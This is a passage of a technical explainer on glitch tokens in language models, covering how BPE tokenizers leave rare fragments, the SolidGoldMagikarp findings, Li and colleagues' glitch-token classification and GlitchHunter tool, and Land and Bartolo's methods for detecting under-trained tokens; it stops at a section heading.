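# Glitch tokens in language models: Yuxi Li's studies, SolidGoldMagikarp and under-trained tokens

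## How tokenizers work, and the discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp in 2023

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model can't handle in simple tasks, such as repeating it. The vocabulary is the fixed list of text pieces, called tokens, that the model reads and writes. Most tokens are common words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and models handle them without trouble. The best-known exception is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became one of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked to repeat it in early 2023, ChatGPT answered "distribute" instead.

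Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then at the AI safety research programme SERI-MATS, published the finding on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. In 2024 Yuxi Li and colleagues sorted glitch tokens by the behaviour they cause, and Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, linked many of the failures to tokens that rarely occur in the training text. Later work covers repairs and how such tokens affect models trained to decline harmful requests. The problem matters in practice because, as Land and Bartolo point out, language models increasingly retrieve and process outside data, and a glitch token in that data can spoil the output.

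### Tokens, embeddings and merges

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's tokenizer, " the" is number 262 and " at" is 379, while the word "Tokenization" takes two tokens. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), the text version of a video lesson by Andrej Karpathy, gives these examples. A token usually includes the space before the word. " SolidGoldMagikarp" with its space is a single token, number 43453, but without the space the tokenizer cuts the name into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp".

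The number then serves as an index into a table with one row per token. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) that training adjusts bit by bit. This row is all that the model receives. The letters inside the token are gone, so whatever the model can do with " SolidGoldMagikarp" depends on how well training has set one row. If the token never turns up in the training text, the row gets no adjustment from being read. (GPT-2 uses the same table a second time, for predicting the next token, a design known as tied embeddings. There the row does change, a complication that comes back below.)

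Tokenizers could avoid odd entries altogether by working with single bytes, of which there are only 256. The price would be very long sequences, and a model can only look at so many tokens at once, 1,024 in GPT-2. Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, is the usual compromise. It counts all neighbouring pairs in a body of text, replaces the most frequent pair by a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary has the size its builders want. Karpathy and Turgutlu run it on the string "aaabdaaabac":

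| Merge | Text afterwards | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | aaabdaaabac | a, b, c, d |
| aa becomes Z | ZabdZabac | a, b, c, d, Z |
| ab becomes Y | ZYdZYac | a, b, c, d, Z, Y |
| ZY becomes X | XdXac | a, b, c, d, Z, Y, X |

The text has shrunk from eleven symbols to five. Z and Y are still in the vocabulary, but neither occurs in the final text, because every Z and Y is now part of an X.

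### Leftover fragments

The same thing happens in real vocabularies, since BPE keeps the shorter tokens after merging them into longer ones. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives the example of "entucky", which almost always appears as part of "Kentucky". The paper's method scores such a token when BPE merges it, dividing the number of times the merged pair occurs by the number of times the token does. A score near 1 means the token rarely occurs outside the longer one.

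Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measure the leftovers in finished tokenizers. For each token they compute

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is how often the token occurs by itself once the full tokenizer has processed a body of text, and F₂ is how often the longer tokens built from it occur. In the tokenizer of the Qwen models, " includ", " delet" and " tremend" have a low R, because " include", " including" and the rest have absorbed them. A low R is not enough, though: "re" and "import" also spend most of their occurrences inside longer tokens, and both are perfectly useful alone. So the authors add a second measure, the entropy of a token's neighbours, which is high when many different tokens can stand next to it and low when only a few can. They compute it for the left and the right side and keep the smaller value. After "includ" come "e", "ing", "es", "ed" and little else,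 whereas nearly anything can follow "re". Tokens that score low on both measures count as leftovers, and in some widely used tokenizers Sun and colleagues put about 10% of the vocabulary in this class. That is a count by frequency. Far fewer tokens than that make a model visibly misbehave.

GPT-2's vocabulary has a nice specimen. TheNitromeFan is another Reddit user, and the LessWrong post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) lists the entries that BPE built on the way to the name:

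| Entry | Token | Count in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| 42066 | "Nitrome" | 8 |
| 42089 | " TheNitrome" | 0 |
| 42090 | " TheNitromeFan" | 0 |

OpenWebText is a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. Entry numbers follow the order of the merges, which start with the most frequent pair and work down. The merge that created " TheNitrome" (42089) came immediately before the one that joined it to "Fan" (42090), so " TheNitrome" must rarely have appeared without "Fan". If it had often appeared alone, its count would have been well above that of the full name, and many other merges would have come in between. Once 42090 existed, the tokenizer used it wherever the full name appeared, and 42089 dropped out of the text. "Nitrome" was merged a little earlier, probably because it is also the name of a game developer.

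Leftover merges explain only the middle entry. The token " TheNitromeFan" is not part of any longer token, yet its count is still zero, so the string must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but missing from the text used to train the model.

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a smaller body of text than the model's training text, and they can reuse it for years. GPT-J and Phi-2, which came from other developers, both reused GPT-2's tokenizer. In OpenAI's case, Karpathy and Turgutlu think it likely that the tokenizer's text contained a lot of Reddit material that the training text lacked. They compare the embedding of a token missing from the training text to unallocated memory in a C program, because the model can look it up but its contents are whatever happened to be there. They say that nobody has definitively confirmed this account.

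### How Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins were originally working on prompt generation, a method for finding the input that makes a given output most probable. With images, this can be done by adjusting pixel values a little at a time. Tokens can't be changed gradually, so they adjusted embeddings instead, while keeping them close to those of real tokens. The method only makes sense if tokens with related meanings have embeddings close together. To check this, they grouped GPT's embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

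The groups mostly made sense. To see what each was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centre. Across runs, they kept getting the same few strings: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint", and some control characters. These strings were unrelated to the groups and mostly didn't belong to them.

They found that many of these tokens had embeddings close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which is the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, the average token lies at a distance of about 1.003 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies at 0.063, the fifth closest of all. They had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the embeddings with the smallest norm, meaning the ones closest to the origin.

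A token in the middle of the embedding cloud is often the nearest neighbour of group centres, for reasons that are mostly geometric. If positions are measured from the overall centroid, each member of a group can be written as c + e, where c is the group's centre and e is the token's offset from that centre. The member's distance from its group's centre is the length of e, while the distance for a token at the overall centroid is the length of c. With hundreds of dimensions, the individual offsets can be long and still average out to zero, so e can easily be longer than c, which puts the central token closer to the group's centre than the group's own members are. A commenter on the second post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), identified this pattern as "hubness", a known property of high-dimensional data.

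In the second post, the centroid rule holds for GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 but is reversed in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2. There, the odd tokens are among the farthest from the centroid, at about 3.3 against an average of 1.84, and the nearest tokens include " It" and " That". Even the smallest GPT-2 has exceptions, since its farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", which Rumbelow and Watkins count among the weird ones. An unusual position among the embeddings was a good clue, but distance from the centroid could not have worked as a general detector.

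### Asking a model to repeat a string

The two researchers found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". For most of the other strings, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

ChatGPT was poorly suited to further testing because OpenAI kept changing it and users could not control its settings. Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and set its temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer every time. They wrote twelve versions of a request like "Please can you repeat back the string", varying the word order and the quotation marks.

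Some answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you." Asked for "StreamerBot", the model produced "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn", it gave "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half, at a temperature where the answer should not vary. Sometimes it answered one glitch token with another. "龍喚士" could produce " Dragonbound", while " Dragonbound" got "Deity" under all twelve wordings. Rumbelow and Watkins had no explanation for why roughly 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the models repeat without difficulty.

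The repetition test measures whether a model can copy a string, not its mood, and the best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the second post. GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string is a bad test. Rumbelow and Watkins instead showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. They ran this on 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, on 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

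| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last column matters most because GPT-J copied every nonsense string but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens, so unfamiliar text is not the difficulty. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several well-used tokens but encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single anomalous one. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) reported the same contrast in ChatGPT, which repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but failed on "TheNitromeFan". Watkins told Vice that changing a letter or a capital generally fixed the problem.

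GPT2-xl does best in the table, and it is also the model in which the odd tokens lie far from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether closeness to the centroid hinders repetition. The table can't show whether it does, because the three models also differ in size and training.

### The sweep through the whole vocabulary

Until then, glitch tokens had turned up by chance. To get a fuller list, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens into "Please repeat" prompts and ran them through davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. A pattern-matching program compared each answer with the original token, ignoring capitalization and quotation marks, and ruled out all but a few thousand. They gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This second filter left 374 tokens, about 0.7% of the vocabulary.

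They sorted the 374 tokens by hand. They called about 133 "truly weird", meaning that ChatGPT stalled on them or made something up, or that davinci-instruct-beta gave an insulting, sinister or bizarre answer. The other 241 were "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeats "ysics" as "physics", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "bsite" as "website". A user can get ChatGPT to write such a fragment, but it strongly tends to complete the word.

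The labels "merely confused" and "truly weird" describe what the models did, and they don't quite separate leftovers from tokens missing from the training text. The merely confused tokens look like leftovers of the "entucky" kind, and failing on them is almost reasonable, since "ysics" practically never appears in text without "ph" in front. But some truly weird tokens are leftovers too, including " TheNitrome" and " practition", which occurs 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings, compared with 9,942 times for " practitioner".

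The boundary between glitch tokens and merely confused ones is not firm either. Rumbelow and Watkins call their own working definition "somewhat fuzzy", and the list in the first post soon grew from 133 to 141. " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear both on that longer list and among the 241 merely confused tokens. The two-stage filter could also miss glitch tokens, because it permanently excluded any token that either model failed to flag. The 374 tokens are best treated as the results of one search with two models in one month.

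ChatGPT at first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then a couple of weeks later as "406", and eventually did not repeat it at all. On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post was published, its authors added a note that ChatGPT seemed to have been patched. The strange behaviour persisted in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying its models directly, especially with the davinci-instruct model. OpenAI did not answer Vice's request for comment.

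### Where the strings came from

On the day of the patch, Rumbelow and Watkins published a third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), on the origins of the strings, which they investigated with a lot of help from readers.

The usernames come from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123 were among its most prolific members. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found several of the names together in the code of a program that maintains the forum's leaderboard. Tens of thousands of comments, each with a username above a bare number, would make the name frequent enough for BPE to merge it into a single token. A developer selecting good prose for training would throw those comments out.

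Other glitch tokens come from websites, software logs and games. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShip" come from the inner workings of a shopping site, "ForgeModLoader" from Minecraft logs, and ten tokens from the game Kerbal Space Program. " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" are characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three more tokens, built from the Japanese for "thirty-one", apparently come from that game's promotion with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. The longest name, "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", appears in text scraped from the sharing site Pastebin, where the labels raw, download, clone, embed, report and print were run together. Its pieces "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint" are entries 30897, 30898 and 30899, so BPE built them one after another.

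A later LessWrong post, *Glitch Token Catalog*, worked through the strings that were still unidentified by searching OpenWebText, and traced all but "?????-" and its doubled form "?????-?????-". (The doubled form is the one that provoked the rudest of davinci-instruct-beta's insults.)

### Finding and explanation

All this shows how the strings could have got into the vocabulary. The third post says that it does not explain why they glitch. The first post briefly addresses that question under the heading "A possible, partial explanation". OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web content but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so the anomalous tokens may have played very little part in training, leaving the model with no settled way of handling them. Rumbelow repeated the idea to Vice but added that it "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness".

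The authors guessed that rounding errors caused the varying answers at temperature 0. If several continuations are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one the model produces. A commenter offered some support for this, reporting that probabilities from OpenAI's models also varied by about 1% between calls on ordinary prompts. That variation normally doesn't change the output, because one continuation is clearly more probable than the others.

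The crowding near the centroid was harder to explain, and Rumbelow and Watkins admitted in their first post that they had no good argument for it. A commenter on that post pointed to tied embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same table to read and predict tokens, so training steadily pushes tokens that never come up towards never being predicted, and they all move together. This effect is real but can't fully explain the crowding, because GPT-J has separate tables for reading and predicting, and its odd tokens sit closer to the centroid than those of the other models. In their second post, Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the embeddings of rare tokens stay near their random starting values, which differ between models. This would fit GPT-J well and might also explain the reversal in GPT2-xl, but they did not test it.

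Later counts from OpenWebText mostly favour the scarcity explanation. " SolidGoldMagikarp", "GoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" all have counts of zero. "ortunately", with a count of 14, behaves like a glitch token in GPT-2, and " volunte", with 34, does not, which suggests a threshold between those counts. " petertodd", one of the most productive sources of strange completions in GPT-3, has a count of 29. However, ".[", which is on the list of 141, occurs in 20,604 of the collection's 20,610 files, so either scarcity doesn't explain that token or it should not have been on the list. OpenWebText also only approximates GPT-2's training text, and GPT-3, which gave the strangest answers, was trained on different text that outsiders could not inspect. In May 2024, Land and Bartolo used models with public weights, one of which also has public training text, to test the link to training.

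## Yuxi Li and colleagues classify glitch tokens, April 2024

Rumbelow and Watkins had searched one vocabulary, using a working definition that they themselves called fuzzy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, wanted a test that a program could apply to any model, a classification of the glitch tokens it found, and a faster search than trying every token. Two of the paper's ten authors, Yuxi Li of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, contributed equally as first authors, so no single result can be credited to Li alone. The group posted a preprint on 15 April 2024 and published the final version that July through FSE, a software engineering conference.

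### The glitch score

Their opening example is " TheNitrome", the leftover token from the history of " TheNitromeFan". They asked Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3 model, about "The Nitrome" with and without the space. With the space, the tokenizer split "Nitrome" into " Nit" and "rome", and the model described a London game studio founded in 2004. Without the space, the name became the single token " TheNitrome", and the model explained that curry is a dish from the Indian subcontinent.

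The definition starts from a function Per(t), which is 1 if the model gives the expected answer for token t and 0 if it doesn't. The glitch score is

C(t) = − (the sum of Per(t) over all tasks and all prompts for each task).

Ideally the sum would cover every task a user could set, but Li and colleagues use three: repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. For "Hello" the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. With one prompt per task, a token the model handles perfectly scores −3 and one it always gets wrong scores 0. The authors set the threshold at −2, so one wrong answer is enough to classify a token as a glitch token.

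For the score, the instructions must be clear to both people and models, and a result is valid only if the model complies without raising a safety or privacy objection.

Each prompt contains three worked examples, followed by the token and the start of a cooperative answer ("Of course! Here is the repeated string"), which makes a refusal less likely. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and ran every experiment five times. In one of the printed examples for the repetition task, the sample answer leaves out a dollar sign from the string to be repeated. This may be a typesetting error, but if the real prompt had it too, the models were given an example of dropping a character.

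### Seven models, 7,895 tokens

The seven models were Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Meta's Llama2-7b-chat and Llama2-13b-chat, Mistral-7b-Instruct, and Vicuna-13b, which is a Llama model with further training. Li and colleagues count three tokenizers among them, with vocabularies of 50,257, 100,260 and 32,000 entries, and these add up to the 182,517 tokens of the study. (There were probably four tokenizers. Mistral's cuts one of their datasets into 4.68 million tokens where Llama's produces 4.86 million, so the two can't share a vocabulary.)

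They found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4.3% of the tokens they examined, compared with the 0.7% that Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-3's vocabulary. It is unclear which test produced the count, because the introduction attributes it to the repetition task and the methods section attributes it to all three tests.

Models with the same tokenizer failed on only some of the same tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 shared 1,827 glitch tokens, a similarity of 65.04% by the authors' measure. The two Llama 2 models shared 1,070, a similarity of 33.56%. As the authors note, the Llama 2 models had the same training data, so a token missing from that data would be missing for both. If scarcity alone caused glitch tokens, the two lists would mostly agree. Either model size matters a great deal, or many entries on the lists are ordinary mistakes made by only one of the models.

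### Symptoms and types

Three of the authors read the models' wrong answers independently, compared their findings, and agreed on five symptoms. The percentages below are shares of the failures on the repetition task.

| Symptom | Example | GPT-4 | Llama2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" comes back as "werden" | 1.91% | 27.25% |
| Incapacity | GPT-4 declines to repeat a slur | 0.98% | 0% |
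| Hallucinatory completion | " davidjl" comes back as "justice" | 0.78% | 15.53% |
| Question repetition | for "BundleOrNil", only the stock phrase "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 23.90% | 27.48% |
| Random characters | "]!=" comes back as "]=!=" | 72.43% | 29.74% |

The strange substitutions that made glitch tokens famous are classified as hallucinatory completions, and they account for less than 1% of GPT-4's repetition failures. Most of its failures involve punctuation. The label "random characters" is too broad for some of these. For example, "]=!=" is "]!=" with one extra "=", and the same slip in a word would have counted as a spelling mistake. On the spelling task, spelling mistakes were the most common symptom in five of the seven models. The length task doesn't distinguish between symptoms, because Li and colleagues classify every wrong number as a hallucinatory completion.

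Glitch tokens also led to longer replies, which averaged 198.56 tokens with no limit on output, compared with 59.34 for normal tokens. Li and colleagues also warn about toxic output, citing the insult that Rumbelow and Watkins had already provoked in 2023.

The second classification sorts the tokens themselves by the characters they contain:

| Type | Example | Text-Davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama2-7b-chat |
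|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word: common words run together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 8.02% | 2.88% | 20.00% |
| Letter: letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 26.07% | 6.31% | 27.42% |
| Character: no letters at all | ")((((" | 36.39% | 47.59% | 5.04% |
| Letter-character: a mixture | "\GeneratedValue" | 16.91% | 34.81% | 1.94% |
| Special: contains non-ASCII characters | "réalis" | 12.61% | 8.41% | 45.60% |

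The authors read the table as showing the influence of the tokenizer, and the columns do differ. But the table has no matching figures for normal tokens. Nearly half of the glitch tokens in Llama2-7b-chat contain a non-ASCII character (one outside the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and signs), which would be striking only if such tokens made up a much smaller share of the whole vocabulary. The types also don't reflect where a token came from. "davidjl" counts as a meaningless run of letters, though it is most of the Reddit username davidjl123, and a leftover fragment such as "romatic" would be in the same class.

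Li and colleagues report agreement among the three readers using Kendall's W, which was 0.90 for symptoms and 0.89 for types. This statistic measures whether people put things in the same order. Neither classification has an order, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the readers chose the same label.

### GlitchHunter

Li and colleagues saw that most glitch tokens lay close together on a two-dimensional map of Llama2-7b-chat's embeddings. Their search tool, GlitchHunter, uses this clustering to look for more glitch tokens near those it has already found.

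GlitchHunter first links every token to the 50 tokens with the nearest embeddings. A link from token i to a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

W = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour. The closest neighbour therefore has weight 1, and the weights of the others fall off with distance. The tool chooses σ separately for each token so that its 50 weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This puts tokens in crowded and in empty regions on the same footing.

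Next, the Leiden algorithm divides this network into clusters with strong links inside and weak ones between them. GlitchHunter draws 5% of the tokens from each cluster and tests them on the model. It keeps the whole cluster if the share of glitch tokens in the sample reaches a threshold r, and discards it otherwise. The tool then builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the procedure until a round removes nothing.

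A small sample can easily miss the glitch tokens in a cluster. If ten of a cluster's 100 tokens are glitch tokens, a sample of five contains none of them about 58% of the time, and all ten are then never detected.

### Checking the evaluation

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight models with public weights and compared it with three simpler methods. Precision is the share of reported tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the method reports.

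| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the vocabulary | 3.21% | 39.27% |
| The same, minus common English words | 7.34% | 30.54% |
| The k-means cluster nearest the centre | 30.14% | 24.43% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.44% | 63.20% |

So a token that GlitchHunter reports is almost certainly on the reference list, but the tool misses more than a third of the tokens on that list. The misses matter more to a developer who wants to clear a vocabulary of glitch tokens.

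The baselines were weak. Two of the three sample tokens at random, and the first of these has an error. A random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, giving a recall of about 50%. The reported 39% results from drawing with replacement, which means putting each token back before the next draw. After half as many draws as there are tokens, a given token has a 61% chance (e^(−1/2)) of never having been drawn. Correcting this baseline cuts GlitchHunter's lead in recall over its best rival from 24 percentage points to 13.

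The improvement over the best baseline scores is 69 percentage points in precision and 24 in recall. The introduction instead gives it as up to 30.14% in precision and 39.27% in recall, which are the best baseline scores, copied from the table.

The algorithm has a bigger problem. The printed version keeps a cluster if its share of glitch tokens is at least r, and the authors report setting this threshold to 0. Every share is at least 0, so the first round would keep every cluster. The procedure would then stop because nothing had changed, and it would output the entire vocabulary, with perfect recall and a precision of a few percent. The reported results are very different, so the program they ran must differ from the one they printed. Perhaps it required at least one glitch token in the sample and tested the remaining tokens one by one at the end. In that case, precision near 100% would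 be no achievement if the same test had produced the reference list.

The source of that list is unclear. The authors say they took it from their earlier study, but that study did not include four of the eight models, among them GPT2-small and GPT2-xl. Dividing the number of tokens found by the recall gives the length of each model's list, which is 349 for both GPT-2 models. Rumbelow and Watkins had found GPT2-small much worse than GPT2-xl at copying even ordinary words, so it would be odd if the two models had the same number of glitch tokens. The match would make sense if the authors had used for both models the list from Text-Davinci-003, which has the same vocabulary.

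The evaluation also does not seem to have used the three-task test. Testing all 32,000 entries in Llama 2's vocabulary used 1.28 million tokens, or 40 per entry. One short request to repeat a string would use about that many, but three prompts with three worked examples each would use several times as many.

The remaining errors are smaller. The running times listed for GlitchHunter average about 83 minutes, but the table gives the average as 72 minutes and 41 seconds, probably a misprint of one digit. The corrected average lowers the time saved over a full sweep from 80% to 77%. The full sweeps average about six hours, although the authors say elsewhere that a sweep takes over a week. The recall printed for ChatGLM-6b, 65.48%, repeats the figure for Llama2-13b-chat. The counts in the same table give about 44.7%, and the overall average of 63.20% is correct only with that lower figure.

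None of this refutes the idea that glitch tokens cluster, and GlitchHunter did find many of them using about a quarter of the resources of a full sweep. But the evaluation doesn't show precisely how well the method works.

### What the three tasks measure

A model receives a token as an embedding, not as letters, so counting the token's letters is hard even when the embedding is well trained. Some of the paper's examples look like ordinary miscounting. GPT-4 gave "(String" eight characters when it has seven, and Llama2-13b-chat gave "findViewById" eleven when it has twelve. Many tokens also begin with a space, and the right answer depends on whether the space counts, so the task may not meet the condition that instructions be clear. Spelling is hard for a similar reason. GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "hierarchy" with "yph" in place of the "i", although the word almost certainly appears in the training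 text.

The slur in the table of symptoms does not meet the other condition, because the definition excludes safety objections and GPT-4's answer that it could not assist is one. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the answer as a model recognizing its limits. This has little effect on the totals, since incapacity of every kind makes up only 0.98% of GPT-4's repetition failures and 2.65% of its spelling failures.

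Li and colleagues use several tasks because they want to test how well a model handles a token in general, and no single task can represent the others. A model might copy a string correctly without encoding any information about its contents. Li and colleagues argue that wrong answers about length also reveal inconsistencies that call for varied tests. Fan, Li and Li (2026) take the same view in *GlitchCleaner* and see the different tasks as evidence that glitch tokens are diverse. The argument is reasonable if "glitch token" means any token on which a model is unreliable, but it fits poorly if the term is meant to identify damaged vocabulary entries, because a single failure on the hardest task is enough for a token to qualify. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) still use all three tasks in *GlitchPatch*, although they report that their ranking of repair methods stays the same without the length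 task.

The number of glitch tokens found varies even when the only test is asking the model to repeat each token. The evaluation of GlitchHunter implies about 2,300 glitch tokens in Llama2-7b-chat. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), whose paper *GlitchProber* has Yuxi Li as a co-first author, worded the request differently and found 6,425 in the same model, and Fan and colleagues found 4,743 with a third wording. If the wording can nearly triple the count, the percentage of glitch tokens in a vocabulary means little without the exact prompt.

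Li and colleagues also measured how often glitch tokens occur in real text. Averaged over the seven models, glitch tokens made up 3.39% of all tokens in Alpaca-52k, a set of instructions with answers. They made up 2.09% in ShareGPT-52k and 2.22% in ShareGPT-90k, two collections of ChatGPT conversations. The authors conclude that glitch tokens are common in practice.

Some of the glitch tokens on the lists are common. Vicuna-13b has about 1,560 glitch tokens by the counts in the evaluation, and these occur 19 million times in ShareGPT-90k, an average of about 12,000 times each, though a few very frequent tokens may account for most of that. One token on Vicuna's list is "doesn" (the first part of "doesn't"), which the model spelled "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". " SolidGoldMagikarp", by comparison, does not occur in OpenWebText. The three-task test classes both common and rare tokens as glitch tokens,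 but a lack of training is an obvious explanation only for the rare ones.

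## Land and Bartolo link the failures to missing training, May 2024

Li and colleagues started from wrong answers and collected the tokens that caused them. A month later, Sander Land and Max Bartolo of Cohere, a company that builds language models, started from the suspected cause by looking for tokens that had rarely appeared in a model's training text. They then checked whether the model failed on those tokens. They call them "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never appeared in the training text.

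### From the vocabulary to a confirmed failure

The method's first step uses only the tokenizer. A program turns each token into text and tokenizes that text again. If the result is a different token or several tokens, the original is "unreachable", meaning that ordinary text never produces it. Cohere's own Command R models had over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all added by hand.

The check doesn't work for tokens that contain only part of a character. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. BPE that works on bytes can split a character's bytes between tokens. Land and Bartolo set aside both these partial characters and the unreachable tokens, because it is hard to generate test prompts for them automatically.

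Next, they rank the remaining tokens by an indicator calculated from the embeddings, and take the most suspicious 2% as candidates. Finally, they prompt the model with each candidate in three ways. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and shows the token going in and coming out about twenty times. Another imitates an assistant that explains phrases, and the third just repeats the token. The model continues each prompt by three tokens. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the candidate at any point, and confirm the candidate only if this stays below 1% in all three prompts.

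Such prompts make copying about as easy as it can be, and they also work on models without any training to follow instructions.

### Two indicators

Most of the models in the study have untied embeddings, meaning separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. In the reading table, only weight decay can change the row of a token that never occurs. Many developers use this setting, which shrinks the model's numbers by a tiny fraction at every step. The row's length after T steps is then

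(1 − ηλ)ᵀ × its starting length,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If each step takes off 0.003%, about 5% of the length is left after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay the row stays at its starting value, which is typically small. In both cases the token ends up with an unusually short embedding, so the first indicator is the norm (the length) of the token's row in the reading table.

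How well this works depends on the training settings. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related open models, apply weight decay only to the numbers in use at a given step, so their unread rows stay short but don't approach zero. Land and Bartolo needed the second indicator for the first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained without weight decay.

The second indicator uses the prediction table, where every row changes at every step. The model summarizes the text so far in a vector h and gives token i the score h · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the token's row. It then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Under the standard training loss, one step changes the row by

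η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h,

where yᵢ is 1 if token i really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0 and the change is always −η pᵢ h, a small push away from h. The vectors h differ from text to text but have an average that isn't zero. Over many steps the differences largely cancel, and all the never-predicted tokens drift in the same direction, away from that average.

Land and Bartolo find this direction from tokens that they already know to be unused, such as reserved entries and the spare rows that developers add to round up the size of the table. With n reference tokens,

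u = (1/n) × (the sum of their rows wᵢ),

and the indicator for any token i is its cosine distance from u:

C(i) = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 if the row points the same way as u, 1 if it is at right angles, and 2 if it points the opposite way. This is the indicator to use with tied embeddings, because the single table gets these pushes even for tokens that never appear in the model's input. Someone has to pick the reference tokens by hand. Land and Bartolo also tried removing the component that all embeddings share before measuring the distance, but this brought no consistent improvement.

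The two indicators can disagree about a token that the model reads but never has to predict, such as a start-of-text marker. Its row in the reading table is well trained, but its row in the prediction table looks like an unused token's.

### The clustering puzzle of 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins had no good explanation for why their odd tokens sat near the centroid in some models and far from it in GPT2-xl. Land and Bartolo's indicators suggest one, although Land and Bartolo don't address the question themselves.

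GPT-J has untied embeddings, and Land and Bartolo chose its candidate tokens by their short input embeddings. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the tokens they confirmed, so its norm must be in the lowest 2%. Rumbelow and Watkins had dropped the idea that these tokens have the smallest norms, but it seems to be right for GPT-J. They don't name the model on which it failed, but they mention 768 dimensions, which fits the smallest GPT-2. In Rumbelow and Watkins's list for GPT-J, the 28 tokens nearest the centroid all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it. The distances would be nearly equal if all 28 embeddings had stayed or shrunk close to zero and the centroid were about 0.06 from zero.

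In the figures that Rumbelow and Watkins published, the 21 tokens nearest the centroid of GPT2-small lie between 1.530 and 1.537 from it, and the 20 farthest from the centroid of GPT2-xl lie between 3.32 and 3.34 from it. These narrow ranges fit the shared drift of tokens in a tied embedding table. Shared drift explains why the tokens cluster, but not why the cluster is near the centroid in one model and far from it in the other.

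Later work on GPT-2 supports the idea that the model learns to keep such tokens out of its output. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the rows of the prediction table with a constant vector that the model adds at its last step. The constant tends to lower a token's score more when the token's row is longer, and many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

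### Checking against real training text

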